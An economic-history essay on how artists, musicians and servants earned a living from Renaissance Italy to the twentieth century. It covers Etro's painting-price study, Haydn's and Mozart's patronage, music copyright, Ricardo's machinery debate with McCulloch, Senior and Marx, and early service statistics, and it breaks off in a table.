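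Larger paintings cost more, as did those with more figures. Adding a second figure raised the price by about 20 per cent, and each further figure added less. Etro suggests that clients could not write quality into a contract but could count figures, which the master usually painted himself. He measured quality by the number of lines that Giorgio Vasari, the first great biographer of Italian artists, gave each painter in 1568. Among painters from outside Florence, a painter with twice the average number of lines earned about 48 per cent more for a similar painting. For Florentines, whom Vasari favoured, the premium was 10 per cent.

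Average prices for paintings in the Papal States were two to three times those in Tuscany or the Venetian Republic. When Etro compared similar works, including works by the same painter in different places, the regional differences were no longer statistically significant. He also found that real prices rose fast from the 1420s, and that by the 1480s a given painter could expect about three times as much for a comparable work. Etro concludes that the market was competitive. Each painter's own style gave him some power over his price, but newcomers could enter the trade and good painters could sell in any region.

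The evidence that prices reflected quality is stronger than the evidence that prices were equal across regions. Only 48 painters appear more than once in the data, so a real difference between regions could easily have gone undetected. Vasari wrote after clients had paid these prices, so he may have given more space to painters whom high prices had made famous, though Etro doubts it.

The art historian Michelle O'Malley takes a different view in *Painting under Pressure* (2013), which Etro quotes at length. She argues that prices "had a social basis", reflecting the relationship between painter and patron, the patron's wish to appear magnificent, and sometimes the painter's hope of attracting new patrons. Admired painters generally earned more for each work, but their prices varied within their careers, and a painting's size or number of figures did not reliably predict its price.

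Etro's regressions are evidence against her account of size and figures, but some of his examples fit her account of uneven careers. Lorenzo Lotto was paid 700 ducats at Recanati in 1506, 500 at Bergamo in 1513 and only 125 in Venice in 1540. Even with Vasari's lines and the painters' regional schools included, Etro's model explains 56 per cent of the variation in prices, so honour and friendship could still have had a large influence. The two accounts are also easier to reconcile than Etro suggests, because competition from rival patrons may have forced a patron to pay a high price that he was willing to pay for the sake of honour.

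Neither account contains much evidence about salaried painters. Most of Etro's prices come from churches and public bodies, and a salaried painter's work for his prince usually had no separate price. Mantegna did receive one late in life, 110 ducats for the *Madonna of Victory*, but this was low for a painter of his fame and equal to about seven months of his starting salary. Raphael, at thirty-one, got a thousand florins for a small altarpiece. Etro attributes Mantegna's low prices to his court post. His study is therefore a better guide to what a court painter could have earned elsewhere than to what he earned at court. If prices did triple by the 1480s, Mantegna's prospects outside the court were probably improving while Lodovico was falling behind with his pay.

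### Assistants and lesser artists

Most people who painted for a living received no letters from princes. Mantegna's master at Padua, Francesco Squarcione, claimed to have trained 137 pupils, and by Julia Cartwright's account he was a poor painter who put his name to their work. An assistant was useful because he could paint so like his master that buyers couldn't tell the difference, and art historians still struggle to. Any fame his work earned therefore went to the master. Etro's prices are what clients paid the master, and it is unclear how much of that reached the assistants.

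Lesser masters earned much less than famous ones, even within a family. Carlo Crivelli got between 220 and 310 florins for altarpieces in the 1480s and early 1490s, while his brother Vittore's known prices run from 40 to 100. Offending a court favourite could also be dangerous. According to one of two men who had copied his engravings, Mantegna had them both beaten and left for dead. The other, Zoan Andrea, took legal action against him. Mantegna seems to have fared badly in the case, and he turned to the marquis for help.

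Isabella d'Este's letters show how differently one patron could treat two painters. She sent Pietro Perugino, who had clients across central Italy, several paragraphs of instructions for a picture, but let him leave out figures if he thought there were too many, and asked him to be content with that. To an artist in Mantua who was decorating her study, she wrote that she was glad he was working hard "so as not be sent to prison". He could paint what he liked inside the cupboards, but would have to redo it at his own expense if it was ugly. Italian Renaissance Learning Resources' *Isabella d'Este Collects* cautions that this letter may not be typical of her, since she could also coax and flatter.

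## Musicians and writers between patron and public, 1750 to 1830

Joseph Haydn worked for one Hungarian noble family for thirty years and had to compose what his prince ordered. But by his time the public had also begun to buy scores and concert tickets. When his prince died in 1790, Haydn went to London, where one concert earned him more than his pension paid in two years. Most of the musicians who had worked under him had to look for new jobs.

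### Haydn's contract of 1761

The Esterházys owned vast estates in and around Hungary, and kept a choir and a small orchestra at Eisenstadt, thirty miles from Vienna. In May 1761 Prince Paul Anton Esterházy hired Haydn, then twenty-nine, as deputy to his ageing music director, or Kapellmeister. Haydn's previous employer, Count Morzin, had run into money trouble and dismissed his musicians.

Hadden's *Haydn* (1902) prints the contract in full. Haydn had to compose whatever the prince commanded, for the prince's sole use, and let no one copy it. He needed permission to write for anyone else. Twice a day he had to go to the prince's antechamber to ask whether the prince wanted to hear the orchestra. He also had to look after the instruments, teach the singers, settle the players' quarrels and make sure they appeared in white stockings and powdered hair. The contract ran for at least three years.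 If Haydn wanted to leave then, he had to give six months' notice. The prince could also dismiss him then, but did not promise any notice.

Haydn's salary was 400 gulden (also called florins) a year, with meals at the officers' table. H. C. Robbins Landon's *Haydn and Eighteenth-Century Patronage in Austria and Hungary* (1983) describes receipts for another 200 a year that the prince paid him secretly, probably to avoid offending the old Kapellmeister, who earned only 400. By 1775 Haydn's pay in money and goods came to 961 gulden, the third highest at the court. An ordinary player earned 240 gulden in cash. A mason then made 27 kreuzer a day, at 60 kreuzer to the gulden, and would have needed 533 working days to earn as much.

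### Officers or servants?

The musicians at Haydn's court ranked as "house officers", and Haydn himself had the standing of an army officer. Landon calls it a profound misunderstanding to picture him as a superior sort of vassal, as writers often have. Single musicians ate in the officers' mess. All the musicians had free lodging, firewood and candles, and those with families also got meat and wheat. They did not share the duties of liveried servants, who belonged to a lower class. By contrast, an archbishop in Poland who hired players in 1767 made them work as liveried servants when he needed it.

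Landon is persuasive about the musicians' rank and comfort, but much of his evidence shows how far the prince's control reached. The flautist Franz Sigl could not play at a ball or in another nobleman's house without special permission. Haydn knelt and kissed the hem of the prince's coat to thank him for favours. Prince Nicolaus, who succeeded his brother in 1762, moved the court for much of each year to Eszterháza, a country palace he had built, and ordered most of the musicians to leave their families in Eisenstadt, according to joseph-haydn.art's *Chronicle*. Pettit would call that domination, even though the musicians lived comfortably.

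Help in hard times also depended on the prince's favour. Nicolaus twice paid to rebuild Haydn's house after fires. But Catherine Dietzl, the widow of a church singer who had served for 24 years, was refused a pension when she was in debt and nearly blind. The answer written on her petition was "nihil" (nothing). The copyist Anton Adolph earned 12 gulden a month and had to buy his own ink. In 1763 he sent the prince a bill listing 3,328 pages he had copied since May and begged for a rise. He got no answer and ran away the next year. His successor, Joseph Elssler, fared no better with the prince, but Haydn paid him privately to copy music for customers abroad. Haydn also spoke up for players whom the prince's officials wanted to dismiss, and usually succeeded, so their security depended partly on how much the prince liked Haydn.

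### The ban that went in 1779

On 1 January 1779 Haydn received a new contract that no longer stopped him from taking outside commissions. According to a blog post by Weeks (2013), *… 1 pig, firewood, and forage for two horses*, it was otherwise only slightly less strict than the old one.

The prince probably gave up very little. A Leipzig publisher had been selling handwritten copies of Haydn's music since 1763, and Paris printers had been issuing it since 1764, all without Haydn's permission. The old clause had prevented Haydn from selling his own work while others sold it freely.

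Once Haydn could sell his music himself, he did so with some skill. The Viennese firm Artaria published six of his sonatas in 1780. In 1782 he wrote three symphonies for sale outside the court and offered them to publishers in Vienna, London and Paris at the same time. A Paris concert society then ordered six more. He felt cut off at Eszterháza, and in a letter of 1781 he called his stay in the country his "misfortune". In the 1760s he had sent written petitions to the prince through a go-between, but by the 1780s, Landon writes, he could get most of what he wanted by talking to him. Twenty years' acquaintance no doubt helped, and so perhaps did the demand for his music elsewhere.

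### The dismissals of October 1790

Nicolaus died on 28 September 1790. As at the Italian courts, appointments lapsed with the prince, and his son Anton could rehire whom he liked. Lamkin (2007), drawing on the family's archives, explains in *History of the Esterházy Musical Establishment 1790 to 1809* that its finances were in a bad state. On 9 October Anton paid off thirty-three singers and players with six weeks' salary each. Nicolaus had left the orchestra and two of the singers a further year's pay in his will, but the twelve opera singers got none of it. Anton Kraft, a cellist on 523 gulden a year, left with 584, while the singer Matilde Bologna, on 1,000 a year, got 116. All of them signed away any further claim on the new prince, and Haydn witnessed the payments.

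Anton kept the nine church musicians, who were the cheapest, most of them earning less than 65 gulden a year. By the middle of December he had also rehired five wind players, because he wanted a band to play at hunts and at meals. Some opera singers found work in Vienna and others went home to Italy. The string players had to look for work in Vienna and elsewhere. A few dismissed musicians came back when someone died or left. The singer Christian Specht joined the church choir in January 1792, ten days after its bass died, and the horn player Franz Pauer returned as a church violinist.

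Haydn did far better. Nicolaus had left him a pension of 1,000 gulden a year, and Anton added a salary of 400 for keeping the title of Kapellmeister, with no regular duties.

The orchestra continued to grow and shrink with the prince's interests and finances. Under Anton's son, Nicolaus II, it reached eighty singers and players in 1808. In February 1813 it had fifty-two, and a month later twelve.

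### Haydn in London

Haydn turned down a post with another prince and an invitation from the King of Naples. He accepted 5,000 gulden, more than six years of his cash salary under Nicolaus, from Johann Peter Salomon, a violinist who put on concerts in London, for new works and an opera. In May 1791 a benefit concert, held for his own profit, brought him £350, or about 3,400 gulden, though Salomon had guaranteed him only £200. Haydn also gave 26 concerts at the home of the Prince of Wales, who was so deep in debt that Haydn had to claim his £100 from a commission of Parliament.

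That August Prince Anton refused to extend Haydn's leave by a year. Haydn stayed anyway, because he and Salomon had already advertised a second season. Anton was still annoyed long after Haydn came home, but kept him on. An ordinary violinist could hardly have taken the same risk. When Haydn died in 1809, he was one of the richest citizens of Vienna, with an estate of more than 60,000 gulden.

### Johnson and Mozart

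Some people broke with a patron while he was still alive. Samuel Johnson, the English critic and poet, contracted with a group of London booksellers in 1746 to write a dictionary for 1,500 guineas. He addressed his plan for it to Lord Chesterfield, a statesman and leader of taste, who gave him £10 and then ignored him. When the dictionary was nearly finished, Chesterfield praised it in a magazine. Johnson wrote to him in February 1755 that he had received no help in the seven years since he waited in Chesterfield's outer rooms. He asked whether a patron was "one who looks with unconcern on a man struggling for life in the water" and then gets in his way with help once he is ashore.

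Johnson could write this because the booksellers, not Chesterfield, had paid for the dictionary. Hadden overstates his role in calling him the man who "struck the death-blow at patronage in literature". Johnson was arrested for a debt of less than £6 in 1756, and in 1762 he accepted a royal pension of £300 a year, although his own dictionary had said that in England a pension generally meant pay to a state hireling for treason.

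Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart worked for the Archbishop of Salzburg, who ruled the town as its prince. In 1781 the archbishop brought him to Vienna and had him eat at the servants' table. Mozart soon saw that he could earn more than his salary of 450 gulden by playing in the city's great houses, but the archbishop limited his outside appearances. "My sole purpose is to make as much money as possible", he wrote to his father that April. In May he asked for his discharge, and in June one of the archbishop's officials, Count Arco, threw him out of the room with a kick. Mozart's letters, the main source for the quarrel, also record Arco's earlier warning that the Viennese would praise him and pay him well at first but want somebody new after a few months.

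In a 1994 paper, the economist William Baumol and his wife Hilda estimated that Mozart earned an average of 2,500 gulden a year working on his own in Vienna, including an allowance for unrecorded fees. He gave lessons, took commissions and played in private salons, and one of his own subscription concerts could bring in 1,000 to 1,500 gulden, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Mozart's Genius Was Well Rewarded* reports. The Baumols thought his income was equivalent to about $175,000 a year around 1990 when measured against other people's wages, but only about $25,000 in terms of what it could buy.

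A historian whose figures had illustrated a newspaper story about the Baumols' work objected strongly in the Los Angeles Times' *Mozart a Yuppie?*. By the Baumols' exchange rate, Vienna's court musicians earned more than $40,000 a year but left estates worth $220. Thirty of the 43 musicians died owning nothing but some clothes. Mozart did earn well until about 1786. Then his income apparently collapsed, and he lost a flat that a countess seems to have lent him rent-free. In the same year the emperor removed the limits on interest rates, which rose as high as 20 per cent. In December 1787 the emperor gave Mozart a court post worth 800 gulden a year, but it came without the free uniform that other court musicians had and did not clear his debts. A month before he died in 1791, he lost a lawsuit over 1,435 gulden he owed Prince Lichnowsky, one of his patrons.

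The critic is right about the dollars, and a nine-year average hides the fall. But nobody disputes that Mozart's first years as a freelancer were very good. Vienna paid him more than the archbishop had, as he expected. Arco was right that this would not last, although it lasted about five years instead of a few months. War then made things worse. After Austria went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1788, higher prices and taxes left nobles and middle-class people with less to spend, and attendance at orchestral concerts fell, as Scherer (2001) notes in *The Evolution of Free-Lance Music Composition, 1650–1900*. Having many customers, as Smith's jeweller did, was little help when all of them had less money.

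### Tickets, print and copyright

Opera was the first kind of music to find a paying public. Venice had six opera houses in 1700. Wealthy families built them and sold the best boxes in advance, while impresarios took on much of the financial risk and paid composers a fee for each new work. In London, Georg Friedrich Handel became his own impresario. He had sold only season subscriptions until 1747, when he began to sell single tickets so that less affluent people could come. Courts were still spending on music too, and Scherer (2003), in *Quarter Notes and Bank Notes*, describes a cultural "arms race" among them that gave eighteenth-century composers more places to work.

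Publishing was harder to live on, because anyone who bought a copy could make more. *Music Copyright and Its Implications for Composers* (Scherer, 2005) reports that engraving a plate for two pages took six to eight hours, but a pirate who engraved his own plates paid the composer nothing. To prevent unauthorized copying, composers had copyists work in the composer's home or divided a piece among several copyists so that none had all of it. Beethoven tried to have each work published separately in the German states, France and Britain.

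Britain's first copyright act, of 1710, gave authors fourteen years' protection for new works, but at first the courts did not apply it to music. *Commentary on Bach v. Longman (1777)* (Deazley, 2008) explains that two composers in London, Johann Christian Bach and Karl Friedrich Abel, went to court over the question, and the judges decided that the act covered printed music. Registrations of music then rose from 35 in the 1770s to 738 in the 1780s and 1,828 in the 1790s.

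Copyright was especially valuable for operas, because without it a theatre could perform one from a copied score and pay the composer nothing. Giuseppe Verdi was the first Italian composer to take full advantage of copyright. In 1850 his publisher worked out that charging many small theatres 250 or 300 lire each would earn more than charging ten or twelve large ones 1,000 each. Few princes would have let a composer on full pay slow down as Verdi did once he became rich. He wrote fourteen operas in the 1840s, seven in the 1850s and two in the 1860s.

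*Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser 2020) compares opera production in Italian states with and without copyright. Whether a state had copyright depended on the timing of Napoleon's victories, so it probably had little to do with how well opera was already doing there. After a state adopted copyright, the number of new operas rose significantly, and the new operas were better, judged by their success at the time and in later years.

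Scherer (2008), in *The Emergence of Musical Copyright in Europe from 1709 to 1850*, could not establish whether copyright drew more people into composing, and he points out that a golden age of music took place in countries that lacked it. Copyright could still have led established opera composers to write more without persuading many young people to take up the profession. The composers of that golden age also had courts competing to employ them.

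### How composers earned a living

Some writers have called Mozart the first true freelance composer. To test this claim, Scherer studied 645 composers born between 1650 and 1849, all those whose music appeared in a 1996 catalogue of recordings and for whom he found enough biographical detail. He scored each way a composer earned a living as 3 for a main activity, 2 for a secondary one and 1 for a minor one. He counted composers as freelance only if they regularly wrote for fees from publishers or impresarios, or for concerts where their earnings depended on the audience. By this strict definition, 44 per cent had done some freelance composing.

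Among those who completed fewer than two operas, 7 of the 94 born between 1650 and 1699 made freelance composing a main or secondary activity. For those born between 1800 and 1849 the figure was 50 out of 101. Scherer also fitted an equation to the whole sample:

$$\text{FREE} = -10.02 + 0.0061\,\text{BIRTH} + 1.177\,\text{OPERA}$$

The equation predicts a composer's score for freelance composing, from 0 to 3, using his year of birth and whether he completed two or more operas. Being born a century later raises the predicted score by 0.61. Completing two or more operas raises it by 1.18, as much as being born about 190 years later. The equation explains only 27.5 per cent of the variation, but it supports Scherer's conclusion that freelance work began long before Mozart, especially in opera, and spread gradually.

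Composers didn't always leave the courts by choice. Court employment fell most sharply among those born after 1800, who began their careers after the Napoleonic wars had disrupted many courts. The sample leaves out anyone whose music nobody records today, so it probably misses most of those who tried and failed to live by selling their music.

### Was the public a freer master?

The composer Georg Philipp Telemann lost a court post to cost-cutting, and later wrote that "whoever seeks life-long security must settle in a republic". He moved to the free cities of Frankfurt and then Hamburg. In Hamburg, though, his security came largely from a salary for teaching and church music, which he topped up with concerts and publishing. Handel had £600 a year from the royal family, about twenty times what a building craftsman earned, and it supported him through years when his operas lost money. Mozart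 had his court post, Johnson his pension and Haydn his 1,400 gulden. The most famous people who sold their work to the public usually also had some steady money from a ruler or patron, generally with few duties attached.

The public had less control over a composer's life than a prince did. In 1765 Prince Nicolaus reprimanded Haydn and advised him to write more for the baryton, a bowed string instrument that the prince played himself. Haydn wrote 126 trios for it over the next ten years. Publishers had preferences too, and wanted music people could play at home. Robert Schumann, a generation after Beethoven, earned 3.66 thalers a page for songs and only 1.12 for symphonies. But he could still write a symphony and accept less money, whereas Haydn could hardly have refused to write the trios.

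A composer who displeased the public was sometimes little better off than one who displeased a prince. Antonio Vivaldi's opera season at Ferrara in the 1730s failed, partly because his style had gone out of fashion, and left him with debts of about sixty times his annual salary. He died destitute in Vienna in 1741. Carl Ditters von Dittersdorf, once the most popular composer of German operas, died in 1799, leaving symphonies that nobody wanted. Rich people also continued to buy prestige through music. Some disliked the taste of concert crowds and hired celebrities such as Beethoven and Chopin to play in their drawing rooms, as the textbook chapter *Public Concerts and Celebrity* describes.

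Ordinary players seldom sold anything directly to the public and instead worked for whoever sold the tickets. In the 1830s the elder Johann Strauss had some 200 musicians under contract and sent them out in groups to the ballrooms of Vienna. By then a violinist dismissed by a prince probably had more employers to try than the Esterházy players had in 1790, which would have strengthened his position. But audiences came to hear Strauss's music, and few would have known the violinist's name. Landon could find no record of what Salomon paid the orchestra that played for Haydn in London.

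## What economists said about the spending of the rich, 1776 to 1867

Adam Smith would have classed Prince Nicolaus's opera singers and footmen alike as unproductive workers. In Book II of *The Wealth of Nations*, he called labour productive if it leaves behind something the employer can sell, as a weaver's work leaves cloth. He counted servants as unproductive because services "generally perish in the very instant of their performance", and he put soldiers, clergymen, doctors, writers and musicians in the same group.

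Smith was interested in what happens to the employer's money, and didn't mean that servants' work was useless. A clothier gets his weavers' wages back, with a profit, when he sells the cloth, but a man doesn't get his footmen's wages back. Smith concluded that an employer grows rich by hiring many workmen and "grows poor by maintaining a multitude of menial servants". Over the next ninety years, economists argued about whether workers gained or lost when the rich spent their money this way.

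The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1825), rejected Smith's distinction between productive and unproductive labour. Smith would have counted the miner who brings coal to the surface as productive, but not the servant who carries it from the cellar to the grate, though both are needed to make a fire. A merchant earning £5,000 or £10,000 a year might spend £1,000 of it on servants. If he dismissed them and became his own coachman and washerwoman, McCulloch wrote, he would probably earn less than £10. McCulloch thought it wasteful to keep two footmen to do one man's work, just as it was to keep two ploughmen to do it.

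McCulloch was right that a service is as real a product as a coat, and statisticians today count servants' pay in national income. But the merchant in his example needed servants to keep earning. Smith's distinction between productive and unproductive labor still applies to a duke, who keeps servants only because he likes having them.

### Ricardo's machine

David Ricardo long believed that machines benefited workers as much as everyone else, apart from the trouble of changing jobs. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to explain that he had been wrong. Workers believed that machines often harmed them, and Ricardo now wrote that this opinion was "not founded on prejudice and error".

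Ricardo distinguished a country's gross produce, everything it makes in a year, from its net produce, the part that goes to landlords and capitalists as rent and profit. He had assumed that the two rose together. Workers' wages come out of the gross produce, so if it can fall while net produce rises, owners can grow richer as workers lose their jobs.

Ricardo imagined a capitalist who runs a farm and also makes other necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and necessities, which he uses to pay his workers for a year. In that year they produce goods worth £15,000. He sets aside £13,000 for the next year's wages and spends the remaining £2,000 on himself, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital.

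One year he puts half his men to work building a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, but ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of goods. He spends his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages.

| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
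| Owner's capital | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

The owner is as rich as before, but £7,500 of his capital is now a machine, so he can't use it to pay wages. With the machine's help, the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods a year, enough to replace their own wages and give him his £2,000. If wages stay the same, nearly three-fifths of the workers lose their jobs. Ricardo asked why the capitalist should care whether his gross income was £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000, so long as his net income didn't fall.

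Ricardo didn't want governments to discourage machinery. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear. In practice, he thought, inventions came gradually, and owners mostly paid for them from new savings, not from money already paying wages. Cheaper goods would also let owners live as well as before while saving more, and in time their savings would employ more people than the machine had displaced. If a country kept machines out, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. But he expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital, because rising wages would push employers towards machines.

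He also described a better case for workers, in which the machine raised output so much that gross produce didn't fall. Workers would then gain first from "the increased demand for menial servants", and also from cheaper goods and the owners' new savings.

### The quarrel with McCulloch

McCulloch was dismayed. Ricardo had earlier talked him out of his doubts about machinery, and McCulloch had just published an article arguing that no machine could reduce the demand for labour. In June 1821 he wrote to Ricardo that if Ricardo was right, the laws against the Luddites, who smashed textile machines, were "a disgrace to the Statute book". Their letters appear in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*.

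McCulloch argued that nobody installs a machine unless it makes goods more cheaply. When cotton becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and the cotton trade hires again. If they don't want more, they spend the savings on something else, and other trades hire instead. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, credits him with the first full account of this link between prices and demand. Marx later called this argument compensation theory.

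Ricardo replied with another example. A manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth a year, worth £2 a yard. He pays 9,000 yards' worth in wages and keeps the other 1,000, worth £2,000. With a machine and the same capital, he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500. Even if the price falls to £1.50, his profit rises to £2,250. Cloth is cheaper and the owner is richer, but there is 70 per cent less cloth and much less to pay workers with. Ricardo agreed that everyone who still had money to buy cloth would gain, but there might be fewer such people.

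McCulloch didn't believe that output could fall so far without the price going up. Ricardo answered that the price might rise for a while, but the dismissed workers would no longer earn the wages that had supported demand.

McCulloch's case was stronger on what machines had actually done. The Oxford economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), knew of no case in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's total output. In Britain, the cotton cloth made for home use had risen from about 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, after the power loom came in. Senior accepted Ricardo's arithmetic but thought the harm came from the cost of building the machine, not from what it could do. If the capitalist had built it over two years with some of the men who made his own luxuries, he would have had as much food for his workers as before.

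Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt Ricardo's example with modern production theory and found that it holds under certain conditions. In one such case, the machine works only on some of the better land. The price of corn still depends on the worst land in use, where nothing has changed, so corn gets no cheaper and the gain goes to landlords as higher rent. They also show that the lost jobs come back as the economy grows. They needed strong assumptions to get Ricardo's exact result, but they don't think this means such losses are rare.

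Other economists, such as Knut Wicksell, objected that a competitive market would not let total output fall when it could be higher, as Ishii notes. Ricardo himself had given them an argument in a March 1820 letter to McCulloch, where he wrote that if displaced workers accept lower wages, other employers have no reason to buy the machine. That would save jobs, but only through lower pay. The fall in output that Ricardo described therefore looks like a special case, but his warning that owners can gain as workers lose is much harder to dismiss.

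### Horses

Ricardo added a case in which workers could lose even if gross produce rose. A farmer employs 100 men and finds that the food for 50 of them could keep horses instead, which would give him a larger harvest. He gains by switching, but the 50 men are out of work unless his income rises enough for him to keep both them and the horses. Ricardo thought that some of them might find work in manufacturing or as servants.

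Senior dismissed the other machinery example as a practical matter but accepted this one. He imagined twenty farm workers who grow enough to feed themselves and six other people who work for the farmer's comfort. Five horses eat as much as eight men and can do the work of ten. With the horses, the farmer can keep eight people working for his comfort instead of six, but the farm supports only 18 people instead of 26, almost a third fewer.

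Senior believed that this was happening in Ireland as he spoke. Like Smith, he thought the cause was that landowners who had once wanted dependants now preferred rent. Five hundred acres that had just fed fifty families might become one farm, on which ten families and their horses grew food for thirty. Senior expected output to recover after a short time and everyone to benefit in the end. In the meantime, the people evicted from Strathnaver would have had to live on two acres by the sea.

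Horses differ from Ricardo's other machine because they keep eating. Building an expensive machine takes food from workers once, but an animal, or anything else that runs on something people need, competes with workers for it every year. This part of Ricardo's argument doesn't depend on how the owner pays for the change, which is probably why Senior could find no answer to it.

### Footmen or furniture

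Ricardo also thought that workers had a strong interest in how the rich spent their income. He argued that a landlord who lived "in the manner of an ancient baron", with many retainers or servants, would employ far more people than one who bought fine clothes, carriages and furniture. Smith had thought that when the rich gave up retainers for luxuries such as diamond buckles, their spending supported at least as many people as before.

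Suppose, leaving profit aside, that a worker costs £20 a year to keep. A landlord who spends £10,000 a year on lace and furniture gives work to the 500 people who make them. As Ricardo observed, he then enjoys his furniture, but it supports no further work. If he takes his income in food and clothing instead, 500 people work to produce those, and he can use these goods to keep 500 servants, so 1,000 people have work instead of 500.

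Ricardo applied the same reasoning to war. If the government takes £500 from a taxpayer to keep soldiers and sailors, the money employs them as well as the people who produce their food and uniforms. When peace comes, the taxpayer goes back to buying wine and furniture, and the discharged men compete for jobs and drive wages down. Ricardo published this six years after Waterloo, when many discharged men were looking for work.

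Senior replied that nobody can spend the same income twice. A landlord who buys food for his footman is only buying what the footman would otherwise buy himself. If he paid the man in money instead, as employers did in India, nobody would think this reduced the demand for labour. Senior added that turning a craftsman into a footman doesn't increase the country's food supply.

That last point is true, but Ricardo described a slightly different case. His lacemakers start growing food and other people become footmen, so there is more food than before. His calculation works if 500 people are out of work and the lacemakers' employers go on paying them to do something else. If everyone already has a job, the footmen have to come from other work, and Senior is right.

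Senior had better arguments about what happens to the workers afterwards. Lace, coats and chairs outlast their first owners. He pointed out that the English poor largely wore clothes made for richer people, and that the better cottages had furniture that could not have been made for the families living there. A craftsman also becomes more skilled every year and can save to set up on his own, whereas a servant learns duties that almost anyone can learn. The craftsman therefore has better alternatives to his current job, which gives him more bargaining power. Senior overstated the contrast, because some service workers, such as Haydn's players, were highly skilled.

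Thomas Robert Malthus also wanted the rich to keep people who made nothing for sale, but for another reason. He feared that if owners saved too much and invested it all in production, there would be more goods than anyone would buy. He thought landlords, servants, soldiers and officials helped prevent this because they bought goods without adding to the supply. Ricardo told McCulloch that Malthus feared machines would make more than people could consume, while he himself feared they might reduce output and leave fewer people able to buy. Most economists of the time rejected Malthus's fear of unsold goods. John Maynard Keynes revived it in the 1930s, although he wanted governments, not only landlords, to make up the missing spending.

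John Stuart Mill took Ricardo's side on servants in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He wrote that "demand for commodities is not demand for labour". In his example, a rich man stops buying velvet and hires bricklayers to build him a house. The velvet manufacturer had paid his weavers from his own capital before he sold the cloth, so the rich man's purchases had only determined what they made. The rich man now pays the bricklayers himself, and the manufacturer can use his capital to employ people at something else.

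### A fixed fund for wages

Most of these arguments depended on the theory of the wage fund. Its supporters held that employers pay this year's wages out of food and other goods that workers have already produced, so the amount available is fixed when the year begins. If $F$ is the fund and $N$ the number of workers, the average wage is

$$w = \frac{F}{N}$$

In Ricardo's example, introducing a machine cuts the fund that supports workers from £13,000 to £5,500. In Mill's, a rich man adds to this fund when he pays bricklayers, but not when he buys velvet. Senior applied the same test against Ricardo, arguing that hiring a footman adds nothing to the fund.

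Frank Taussig, a Harvard economist, found in *Wages and Capital* that Ricardo never set out the wages-fund theory carefully. Ricardo did assume that workers would get all the food on hand in a given season, whatever happened to prices. Taussig also wrote that Ricardo lost sight of workers who, like retainers, lived on a rich man's income instead of a capitalist's investment. That is true of most of Ricardo's work, but it overlooks his example in "On Machinery" of an ancient baron who spends his income on retainers.

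Mill gave up the idea of a fixed fund for wages in 1869, after William Thornton attacked it. He accepted that an employer can raise wages with money he would otherwise have spent on himself, until doing so would ruin him or drive him out of business. If so, a factory owner's footmen and his factory hands compete for the same money, and a successful strike at the factory could cost a footman his job.

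Without a fixed fund for wages, neither Ricardo's claim that servants are always an addition to the workforce nor Mill's sharp distinction between buying velvet and hiring bricklayers holds. Economists now generally think the demand for labour follows from the demand for what it makes. A simpler version of Ricardo's advice still holds, because some of the things rich people buy take much more labour than others. Nearly everything a man spends on a footman goes to the footman, while the price of a carriage also covers timber, iron, rent and the coachbuilder's profit.

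In one version of the example that Freni and Salvadori rebuilt, landlords receive the gains from a machine and spend them on a luxury. If labour alone makes the luxury, the landlords need an extra income of 8,250 units of corn to replace the jobs lost to the machine. If making the luxury takes as much equipment per worker as farming does, they need more than 165,000 units, over twenty times as much, to be sure of replacing those jobs.

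### Marx and the servants of 1861

Karl Marx admired Ricardo's honesty in changing his mind, but thought Ricardo had kept too much of his old theory. In notebooks from 1861–63, later published as *Theories of Surplus Value*, Marx mocked the idea that the food dismissed workers used to eat must go on feeding them. He argued that merchants could export it, or it could become cheaper so that other people ate more. He pointed out that England's cotton output and exports grew enormously while its hand-loom weavers slowly starved.

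Marx also dropped the weakest part of Ricardo's case, the claim that machines harm workers by reducing total output. He argued that machines can harm workers even when output stays the same or rises, because employers can pay out less of it in wages. This avoids the objection that McCulloch and Senior made from the cotton figures. Marx accepted that new jobs would appear in the long run, but thought they would mostly go to the next generation and not to the people who had lost theirs.

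Owners with higher incomes could also afford more servants. Ricardo had listed this among the benefits of machinery, and Marx sarcastically called it "a fine prospect" for the working class. Marx also objected on political grounds that people who live on the owners' spending come to share the owners' interest in keeping profits high.

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx cited the 1861 census of England and Wales, which recorded 1,208,648 servants, slightly more than all the people who worked in textile factories and mines combined. He thought this was because machinery had made factories so productive that the owning classes could employ a growing part of the working class in their own houses, as what he called modern domestic slaves.

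This is possible, and it happens on Senior's farm when the horses arrive. But the census count of servants doesn't show how many had gone into service because a machine had taken their work or their parents' work. A growing middle class and the shortage of other jobs for young women could have produced much the same figure.

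## Domestic service from the Victorian household to today

England and Wales had almost 1.5 million servants in 1931, more than in the 1861 census that Marx cited. By 1951 the number had halved. Few servants belonged to a union and hardly any labour law covered them, yet their pay rose and their hours shortened. They gained most when other employers wanted their labour. There is much less evidence that they gained because their employers grew kinder.

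### How many servants there were

Domestic service employed more women than any other trade in nineteenth-century Britain. *Female relatives and domestic service in nineteenth-century England and Wales* (You, 2023) puts nearly 9 per cent of adult women in service in 1851. It also counts women who kept house for relatives, and tentatively concludes that service employed more women than all manufacturing combined.

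For later decades, the best comparison is *The Number of Servants, 1900-1940* (1946), in which the American economist George Stigler assembled census figures for several countries. The table combines these with figures from two of his other works, *The Characteristics of Servants* (1946) and *Routine Personal Services* (1956).

| Census year (US / England) | US servants | Per 1,000 US families | Share of US working women in service | Servants, England and Wales | Per 1,000 families, England and Wales |
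|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 / 1901 | 1,509,000 | 94 | 30.5% | 1,344,000 | 192 |
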